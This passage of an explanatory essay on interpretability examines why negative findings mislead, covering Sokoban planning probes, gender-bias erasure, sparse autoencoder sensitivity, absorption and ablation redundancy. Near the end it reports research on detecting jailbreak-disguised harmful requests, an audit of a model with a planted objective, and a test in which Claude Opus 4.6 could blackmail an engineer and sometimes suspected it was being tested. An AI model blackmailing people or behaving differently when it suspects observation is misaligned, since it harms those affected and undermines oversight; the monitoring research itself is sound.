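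People can easily read "model-free" as a claim about the agent. Researchers have usually associated planning with agents that have an explicit world model, and earlier definitions of planning assumed one. Those definitions rule out planning in a model-free agent before anyone examines its internals.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Agents of this design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, do better when given extra time before they move. This looks like planning, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

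Bush and colleagues defined planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result. This definition doesn't mention an explicit world model. They picked two variables for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". Linear probes trained on the agent's activations predicted both variables far better than probes trained on the raw board.

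To test whether these plans affect behaviour, they built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of puzzles the agent then solved by the long route, along with results for random vectors of similar size.

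| What the edit redirected | Probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's path, final layer | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path, final layer | 80.6% | 4.1% |
| A box's path, first layer | 56.2% | 31.5% |

This is good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans was weaker, because it came mostly from examples in which the agent seemed to extend a route, run into a problem and switch to another. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) supplied a mechanism in a separately trained agent of the same design. The two papers share an author.

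Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the network's 96 channels (grids of activations laid out like the board) hold the planned paths. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. Connections between the channels extend a path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over. The connections also encode how each action changes a position, so they form part of a learned model of the environment.

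When the researchers stopped the path channels from carrying information between steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The pattern recurred in four more networks they trained from different starting points.

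The label "model-free" is still true, because the training method has no explicit model. But this evidence refutes the inference that an agent trained this way can't plan. How often other model-free agents plan is less clear. Bush and colleagues report some evidence from a second game and a different kind of network, but say the general question remains open.

### Gender bias after its removal

The last case is a claim that a method had removed gender bias from word vectors, the lists of numbers that a word-embedding model uses to represent words. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by the projection of its vector on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They then set that projection to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. By this measure, words such as "nurse" no longer had any gender bias.

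Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured the bias another way. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and used a standard algorithm, given no gender labels, to sort their treated vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the treatment. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

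They ran the same tests on a second method, which tries to confine gender to one number during training so that users can discard that number. The clusters were 85.6% accurate and the classifier was 96.5% accurate.

This happens because removing one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The original researchers had noticed this in a longer version of their paper and called it "indirect bias", but hadn't measured how much of it remained after they applied their method.

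What remains might be ordinary meaning rather than gender bias, since nurses and caregivers do similar work, and the clusters can't separate the two. Gonen and Goldberg reply that discrimination is more likely to work through such associations anyway, which is a good answer for anyone concerned about the outcome. A program that screens job applications could learn to favour some stereotypically male words and extend the preference to others, without using the direction from "she" to "he".

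Researchers have since found exact ways to prevent linear probes from detecting a concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, note that nonlinear predictors can still recover the concept afterwards, and call full erasure largely an open problem. Their method tries to make the vectors for each gender follow the same distribution. If the distributions matched exactly, no probe could do better than guessing from how common each gender is, so the claim of removal would no longer depend on the choice of probe. In practice, the method can only match the distributions approximately, using finite samples. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that, under certain assumptions, erasure is complete if their model reconstructs the original vectors perfectly and its code is independent of the concept. With real data,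 these conditions will also hold only approximately.

### Keeping a list of the descriptions tried

Anyone who reports a negative finding should list the descriptions they searched under, and anyone judging one should ask for the list. It needs at least three kinds of entry:

- **Variables.** Did the researchers look for the property itself, or also for related quantities that the task depends on? In Othello these include who owns a disc, who placed it and whether it has just flipped.
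- **Coordinate frames.** Did they measure it in absolute terms, or also relative to the current player, the agent's position or the present moment? The Sokoban probes worked on what would happen at a square in the future.
- **Shapes.** Did they allow only a single direction, or also a circle, a set of separate clusters or a combination of several variables?

The list can never be complete, but the task often suggests which entries matter most. It helps to ask which changes to the input would leave the correct output unchanged. In Othello, swapping the colours of all the discs and the players leaves the legal moves the same, so colour labels were a doubtful choice from the start.

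Probe results can also suggest that the right description hasn't been tried yet. When a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, as in Othello, the information is there, and a linear probe may find it under a better description. If both fail and the nonlinear probe had enough training data, trying other descriptions is less likely to help.

The more descriptions researchers try, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to work by luck. If each of 20 useless descriptions has a 5% chance of passing a test, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Researchers should therefore list the descriptions that failed as well, and use new data to retest any that passed.

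Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features beyond the circles and say they don't know why. They give four possible explanations: they failed to interpret some candidates, most such features need more than two dimensions, their clustering is too weak, or there aren't many to find. Each of the first three suggests a further search. Similarly, if a report in 2022 had said "linear probes failed for black, white and empty; we have not tried labels relative to the player", readers would have known which experiment to run next.

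## Third step: measure what the search would have missed

A researcher can look for the right variable in the right form and still miss it because the search isn't sensitive enough. If the researcher can estimate the search's sensitivity, they can also estimate how likely it is that the variable is present despite not being found.

### From sensitivity to probability

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the feature is present, and let $s$ be the sensitivity. Assume for simplicity that the search never reports a feature that isn't there. It can then come back empty for two reasons. Either the feature is present and the search missed it, which has probability $p(1-s)$, or the feature is absent, which has probability $1-p$. The probability that the feature is present despite the negative finding is therefore

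$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + 1 - p}.$$

Put another way, a negative finding multiplies the odds of presence by $1-s$. The table gives the probability that remains.

| Sensitivity | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 9% | 48% | 89% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

If someone thinks a feature is as likely to be present as absent, they learn almost nothing when a search with 8% sensitivity fails to find it. After a failed search with 95% sensitivity, the probability that it is present falls to about 5%. People who started with different beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same negative finding. Someone who was 90% sure of the feature before the search with 95% sensitivity should still give it a 31% chance afterward.

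False alarms change this only a little. If the search also reports one in five absent features as present, the 5% becomes 6%.

A second search helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. Two independent searches, each with a sensitivity of 70%, together miss 9% of features. If both find nothing, an even chance that the feature exists falls to about 8%. If the two searches miss the same features, the probability stays at 23%, where the first search left it. Running a second sparse autoencoder of the same design on the same data is probably closer to this case than to independence.

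### How silent is a "dead" neuron?

The simplest label of absence in a network is "dead", for a neuron or latent that never, or almost never, becomes active on the data researchers run. Suppose a neuron is active on a fraction $r$ of inputs and the inputs are independent. The chance that it stays silent on $N$ of them is $(1-r)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

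If a neuron never activates on $N$ independent inputs, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that its true activation rate is below about $3/N$. A neuron that never activates on 10,000 inputs could therefore still respond to about three in every 10,000.

Researchers define dead latents differently. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) call a latent dead if it is active less often than once in a million. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count a latent as alive if it is active even once in their data, so running more text could change the same latent from dead to alive. To show with 95% confidence that a latent meets the one-in-a-million standard, a researcher would need about three million independent inputs without a single activation. Even then, in a model that processes a billion tokens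 (words or pieces of words) a day, the latent could still be active hundreds of times daily.

Neighbouring tokens also share a subject, so three million tokens of ordinary text are not three million independent inputs. If the text comes in excerpts of 512 tokens, there are only about 5,900 excerpts. For a latent that responds to a topic, it makes more sense to count excerpts than tokens, and by the same rule the latent could still respond to about one excerpt in 2,000. The bound also applies only to the kind of text tested, so a neuron that responds only to Welsh will look dead on any amount of English.

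### Known features in artificial data

Measuring sensitivity requires cases where the right answer is known. Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each sample by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four sparse autoencoder designs on the samples. Each had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents, though nobody would know the correct numbers for a real model.

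In one version of the test, every feature was equally common, appearing in one sample in 160. TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), yet they still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good.

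In a more realistic version, features ranged in frequency from about one in 16 samples to one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. The share of variance explained did not reflect this roughly fivefold difference.

The recovered features were almost all among the most common. Feature frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so we can estimate the detection limit. A design that found exactly the most common 8% would have missed features that appear in fewer than about one sample in 35. For TopK, which found 43%, the limit would be about one in 1,100. The most common 8% also account for about 55% of all feature activity, which helps explain how a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features in them.

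Using 8% in the formula for every feature would therefore be a mistake. In this experiment, sensitivity was close to 1 for a very common feature, but close to zero with every design for one that appears in 1 of every 10,000 samples. A negative finding about the rare feature would barely change its probability.

These rates do not carry over directly to language models, because the artificial features occurred independently, whereas real ones are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, since three of the four designs already failed the simplified test. That isn't certain, because features may interfere with each other more in their crowded artificial space than in a real model. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features interfere with any one reading by about $0.1 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$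 of a feature's strength. The same rough calculation gives 0.26 for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 2,304-dimensional activations, assuming 160 active features.

Recovery also depends heavily on settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in another experiment, on artificial data with 128 features, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of latents allowed to be active rose from 20 to 50. The experiments show that reconstruction can be good even when sensitivity is very poor, but we can't use them to determine the sensitivity of a particular search in a real model.

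### Scores that a random dictionary can match

Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders for real models by other scores, such as how well a language model can describe what activates each latent. Those scores could stand in for sensitivity if they tracked how many true features a dictionary contains. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether they do by using random baselines, in the experiment that Shi and colleagues cite. One baseline kept each latent's direction within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. The table compares this baseline with full training.

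| Evaluation | Fully trained | Kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This baseline is less random than it sounds, because its latents could still have learned a good deal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can stay within 37 degrees of its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, on a scale where unrelated directions score near 0 and identical ones score 1. A stricter baseline, which fixed the directions completely, explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing.

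Even so, at one setting the dictionary with fixed random directions and the fully trained one both scored 0.70 at detecting a concept from a single latent. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will align with a concept by chance. So a good score on that test is poor evidence that the dictionary contains a latent for some other concept the network represents.

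### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

*Scaling Monosemanticity* described the problem of rare features in a real model in 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked. It evidently had information about them, so they served as a positive control. The researchers could find latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents.

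A dictionary was more likely to have a latent for a concept that appeared more often in the training data. It had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including something mentioned once in a billion tokens. The dictionary with 34 million latents had only about 12 million live ones.

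This pattern was observed in one model with an early generation of sparse autoencoders, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere, but its cause is general. Training pushes a dictionary to reduce the total reconstruction error, and missing a rare feature adds very little to that total. In the artificial data above, a feature of average strength that appears in one sample in 10,000 accounts for about 0.0005% of the variance.

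### Latents that stay silent when they should be active

Even if the dictionary contains the right latent, that latent may fail to activate. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu measured how often this happens. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activated it and asked a language model to write 10 more with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

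They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested did well. But of 1,347 latents whose meaning seemed clear, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Someone looking at the texts that activate such a latent would see a clear concept and no sign that the latent misses most other examples of it.

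A latent might fail to activate on a new text because the text is a poor example. To check this, human judges compared texts with a latent's original examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. They also rated all the texts written for unrelated latents as weakly related or unrelated. This suggests that most of the failures were due to the latents rather than to poor examples.

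The study probably overstates the sensitivity of the dictionary as a whole. Tian and colleagues left out latents for which they couldn't find 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that didn't respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. This removed about 79% of the 10,000 latents they had sampled, including the rare ones.

Huang and colleagues looked at less common latents directly. They reworded texts without changing their meaning and checked whether the same latents stayed active. In GPT-2, latents active on at least half of the inputs almost always stayed active. Latents active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs stayed active 65% of the time in the smallest dictionary, and 58.5% of the time in one that was four times as large and also let more latents be active at once.

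To separate the two changes, they trained dictionaries with every combination of three sizes and three limits on active latents. Size made little difference. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the average sensitivity of the less common latents from 64.5% to 49.7%. A TopK autoencoder ranks its latents for each input and discards those below a cutoff. Many of the less common latents rank just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording can move other latents above them. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6%.

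Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that average sensitivity fell as dictionary size grew in seven kinds of sparse autoencoder. The two studies used different models and tests, so size may matter in some designs and not in others. Huang and colleagues also call latents "rare" when they are active on as many as one input in 20, and exclude those active on fewer than one in 200. Neither study tested the detection of properties nearly as rare as one in a million tokens.

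### Absorption, step by step

Absorption is one well-understood cause of silent latents, as with the "French recipe" latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows why training produces it. Absorption happens when one feature never occurs without another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1.

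1. A dictionary that matches these features has one latent for each. On the word "short", both latents are active at strength 1, for a total activity of 2.
2. Another dictionary keeps the "starts with S" latent but points the "short" latent along the sum of the two directions. That sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so this latent alone can reconstruct "short" perfectly with an activity of about 1.41.
3. The "starts with S" latent must now stay silent on "short", or the reconstruction would contain that feature twice.
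4. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but the second uses less activity. Training penalises activity, so it favours the second.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the broader feature's latent did not fire if the narrower feature was present. The broad feature occurred 25% of the time and the narrow one 5%. At those frequencies, the two features would produce an average activity of 0.30 in the matching dictionary and about 0.27 in the absorbing one.

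The researchers found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One latent responds to most words that start with S but not to "short", which activates a latent of its own. The "short" latent's direction has only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to a linear probe for "starts with S", but the latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it hurt the model's ability to give the first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information in the "short" latent, where someone searching for a first-letter latent would be unlikely to look.

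*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every dictionary it tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and found it more often in larger and sparser ones. Its measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. This leaves out cases where several latents absorb the feature together. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later position in the text.

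No dictionary identified first letters as well as the linear probe did, so running a probe on the examples where a latent doesn't activate is a practical check for absorption.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder's latents may not capture all the information in the original activations. The autoencoder's error is the difference between those activations and its reconstruction of them. If a dictionary explains 85% of the variance, the other 15% is in the error, and a search of only the latents leaves it unexamined.

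The error that a sparse autoencoder leaves has structure, so ignoring it could do more harm than ignoring random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations. It also found that larger autoencoders had large errors on mostly the same texts as smaller ones, which is a reason not to treat searches with a small and a large dictionary as independent in the calculation above.

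The error could contain many features or none that matter. One way to test for a particular property is to train one probe on the original activations and another on the reconstruction, then compare them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in 2025 for a safety-relevant property.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect users who ask a model for help with something harmful. They used Gemma 2 9B, a larger Google model, and took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones that only ask the model to count the words in a dangerous request.

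The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and disguises from those in training. The researchers expected the sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on this test because they thought a probe that relies on a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, scoring above 0.999 even on the new kinds of prompt. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single latent could separate even the training examples properly. A combination of about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on new kinds. The researchers suspected that the autoencoders had seen too little chat, so they trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap.

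A search for a harmful-intent latent would therefore have turned up nothing fully satisfactory, while one of the simplest tools available read the property almost perfectly. The team lists several possible explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of latents for it.
- The dictionary may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form.
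- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from it.
- It may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real one, so that a probe built on latents has no reason to prefer the real one.

They suspect a mixture of these.

In the discussion of the post, Marks disputed that the experiment tested whether the dictionary was complete. He argued that even if an autoencoder broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. A member of the team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that one this large suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

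Marks is right about the probes built on a few latents, but his objection applies less to the ordinary linear probes the team also trained on the autoencoder's whole reconstruction. These did not have to rely on a few concepts, so any loss reflects what the reconstruction left out or distorted. The table gives the drop in score compared with a probe on the original activations.

| Autoencoder | Prompts like those in training | New kinds of prompt |
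|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On new prompts, the score fell from above 0.999 to about 0.95, meaning the probe ranked about 5% of pairs wrongly instead of less than 0.1%. The score barely fell on prompts like those in training, so a team that measured sensitivity only on such prompts would have concluded that the autoencoder preserved essentially everything.

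The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. Early on, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they then noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. Doing so probably improved the linear probe too.

The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, citing its own negative results and those of others, including one from a much broader comparison.

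### A comparison on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or telling whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they compared probes built on latents with five standard kinds of probe built on the original activations. They chose the best method on one set of examples and scored it on another, so that luck on the final test couldn't determine which method they chose.

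Probes built on latents did better than the standard ones on only 2.2% of the datasets. On average, they were also no better when there were few training examples, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

A probe built on latents can do slightly worse than a standard probe and still detect the property well, so a win rate of 2.2% does not mean a sensitivity of 2.2%. The result shows that a standard probe is usually at least as good at finding a property that someone can name and collect examples of. A report that such a property has no latent should therefore include a standard probe's result on the same activations.

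One of their cases shows that a latent can pass its test and still work only on a narrow range of text. A latent for "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English sentences, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who knew only the English result might have concluded from the lack of response that a French text didn't mention a living room.

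The result also depends on how strong the comparison method is. Another group had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents when a probe could use every position in the text instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found something similar, with latents doing better on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% once they gave the standard probes a good way to use the whole text.

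### Discovering unknown concepts

In their 2026 position paper, *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that results like these concern the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. They write that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on concepts people already know, but are especially powerful for discovering concepts people don't know. They believe this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones.

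The question-mark latent at Google DeepMind fits this view, since nobody had thought to look for question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues reported a similar case, in which a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. The researchers later found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same errors, so the discovery didn't require an autoencoder.

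Even if Peng and colleagues are right, their argument supports positive findings much more than negative ones. A tool can find many surprising things and still miss most of what is there. Its sensitivity is also hardest to measure for unknown concepts, because nobody has a list to check against. It can only be tested on known concepts, where the tool has done worst.

### Newer tools and known targets

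Newer tools, such as the natural language autoencoder, need the same kind of measurement. This autoencoder, the activation-to-text tool from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, doesn't depend on a fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it on five tasks where they could anticipate what information the activations held, and its performance improved during training. On a classification task, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

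The researchers used these known targets to compare versions of their tool. They didn't run linear probes on the same tasks, so we can't tell from the scores whether the tool misses things that a probe would find. They point out that a language model given the original text would probably score highly on all five tasks. Their tool did better than sparse autoencoders in an audit of a model with a planted objective, but that audit covered only one known target.

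They also report a clear miss in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the autoencoder detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it. The researchers had examined activations at only 50 random positions in responses several thousand tokens long. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of catching something only if it appears in at least about 6% of the response. Sampling may not fully explain the miss, because even positions right beside the written suspicion often yielded descriptions that didn't mention it.

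### How many known targets are enough?

A researcher can estimate the search's sensitivity by running it on known targets and counting how many it finds. The rule of three applies here too. If the search finds all 20 targets, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. If the feature had an even chance of being present before the search, a negative finding would leave up to a 12% chance that it is present. A researcher who wants to be 95% confident that the sensitivity is at least 95% needs the search to find about 60 targets out of 60.

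The targets must also resemble the thing sought, especially in how often and in what kind of text it occurs. The harmful-intent experiment had thousands of known examples, but the loss showed up only on the unfamiliar ones. If a dictionary easily finds sixty common concepts, that is little evidence that it would find one that appears once in a million tokens. It may help to sort the targets by frequency and report sensitivity separately for each group, because an average over all of them will mostly reflect the largest group.

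Nobody has 60 known examples of dangerous goals that a model has developed by itself. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes to estimate the sensitivity of a search for such goals, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the substitutes resemble the real thing.

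## Fourth step: test for redundancy when removing a part changes nothing

Finding information in a network doesn't show which parts use it. A part may have a role even if ablating it changes nothing, because another part may be able to do the same job. Similarly, a person can live after losing one kidney, even though both kidneys were filtering blood.

### Two heads, either of which is enough

Suppose a model has to copy the name "Mary" to the end of a sentence, and two attention heads, A and B, can each do it alone.

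| Heads removed | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Mary |
| A | Mary |
| B | Mary |
| A and B | Wrong name |

Removing either of the two heads alone has no effect, but the model fails when both are removed, so the conclusion that neither head matters is false.

Removing heads in pairs would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 single heads to remove, but

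$$\frac{144 \times 143}{2} = 10{,}296$$

pairs and 487,344 triples. If a researcher tests each removal on 100 sentences, the triples alone take nearly 49 million runs of the model. There are about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations of all sizes.

Removing larger groups takes fewer tests. If removing 20 heads together changes nothing, the model probably doesn't depend on any pair among them, so one test replaces 190 tests of individual pairs. A researcher can also choose the groups at random. If each head has a one in ten chance of being in a group, A and B will both be in about 1% of the groups. By the rule of three, 300 random groups have about a 95% chance of removing the two together at least once. But each group contains about 14 heads, and removing that many may do enough general damage to hide a small effect. Removing a group may also change nothing because the heads that can replace it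 are outside the group.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

That happened in one of the best-known circuit studies. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, predicts which of two names should come next. In one example, Mary and John have gone to the store, and the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model favours the correct name over the other in 99.3% of such sentences. On average, the correct name's logit, the score the model gives a word before scores are converted into probabilities, is 3.56 higher than the other name's.

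The researchers traced the answer back to three "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it. Other heads detect that "John" appears twice and turn the name movers' attention away from that name. To check whether other heads did the same job as the name movers, the researchers removed all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated their search in the damaged model and found other heads doing the copying. They called the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, but two attended equally to both names and copied both, and another mostly copied the wrong one. Inspecting the intact model would therefore not have identified all eight as backups. When an ablation has little effect, the search is worth repeating with the part still missing.

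Ablating an essential part can also have no effect if the replacement preserves the relevant information. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. They didn't average over the original sentences because all of those repeat a name, so the average would still have carried that fact.

The model had redundancy in its MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that follow each attention layer, as well as in its attention heads. Removing any one MLP layer except the first left the model able to do the task, but removing all of them after the first made it fail.

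The researchers' final circuit had 26 heads. With every other head knocked out, it kept 87% of the logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's logit, came even closer to the full model. So a circuit that can do the task alone may still lack parts the model can use. In the two-head example, a circuit containing only A would pass this test perfectly.

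Wang and colleagues looked for missing parts by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, performance should drop equally in both. Removing A from the A-only circuit leaves nothing, while the full model still answers through B, so the test shows that the circuit is missing B.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model, which wrongly suggested that the circuit was complete. When the researchers built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

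### Self-repair in a larger model

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers. They gave 1,209 prompts that tested factual knowledge to a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers.

The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when they remove the layer and let the later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers lose an input they may need, which could have made it larger. When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also pushed it down less.

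In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer contributes 2 points directly, removing it then lowers the logit by only about 0.6. In general, with a direct contribution $d$ and a restored share $r$,

$$\text{observed drop} = d(1 - r).$$

A test that can reliably detect only drops of 0.5 or more would miss a layer that contributes 1.6 points. Larger contributions also brought larger compensation. At layer 23, the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response.

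Compensation was usually incomplete, so ablation still gave some signal. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as proof that a part is unimportant. Measuring only direct effects isn't enough, because early layers have almost no direct effect and work through later layers. If a part has a large direct effect but removing it changes little, redundancy or some other compensation is the likely reason. If the direct effect and the effect of removal are both near zero, the part is more likely to have no role, though an early part with a backup could give the same result.

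Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that ordinary training may sometimes break parts of a network and so reward robustness, but they call this a conjecture. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) is a more recent study of the effect.

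Self-repair makes ablation misleading for someone who wants to know which parts produce an answer in the intact network. But if they want to know whether removing a part would take away a dangerous ability, an ablation with no effect correctly shows that it wouldn't.

### Three measures of damage

An ablation can also seem to have no effect because the researcher measures the wrong outcome. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* compares loss (the penalty for giving the correct next word a low probability), the share of correct predictions and the correct word's logit. It concludes that three of its five candidate groups passed as circuits, one passed weakly and one failed. The table shows the three tests on natural text.

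| Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random groups | Correct predictions | Change in correct word's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in OLMo 1B | +1.44 | −0.12 | 27.8% to 10.4% | −4.88 |
| 9 in Pythia 1B | +0.05 | −0.24 | 27.9% to 21.1% | −3.00 |
| 22 in OLMoE | −0.65 | −0.08 | Down 1.7 points | −1.52 |

The OLMoE figures are for the type of text on which the method found the group.

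Pythia lost about a quarter of its correct predictions when the heads were removed, but someone who looked only at the loss would probably have reported no effect. The loss hardly changes, even though the correct word's logit falls by 3 points. The paper suggests this is because later parts of the network partly rebuild what the missing heads supplied.

That may be right, but the logit is weak evidence for it. For each prediction,

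$$\text{loss} = \log\left(\sum_j e^{z_j}\right) - z_{\text{correct}},$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of word $j$. If the correct word's logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. So the competing words' logits probably fell by about as much. Lowering every logit by the same amount doesn't change any probability, so much of the 3-point fall may have done no damage that needed repair. The fall in correct predictions is better evidence that these heads matter. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two names, because a shift common to both cancels out.

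The OLMoE group failed because removing it improved the loss. The paper also counts the fall in the correct word's logit as a change in the wrong direction, although a fall indicates damage under the paper's own criteria. The drop in correct predictions was no larger than random removal might cause, so only the loss clearly changed in the wrong direction. On the other texts, removing the group improved all three measures.

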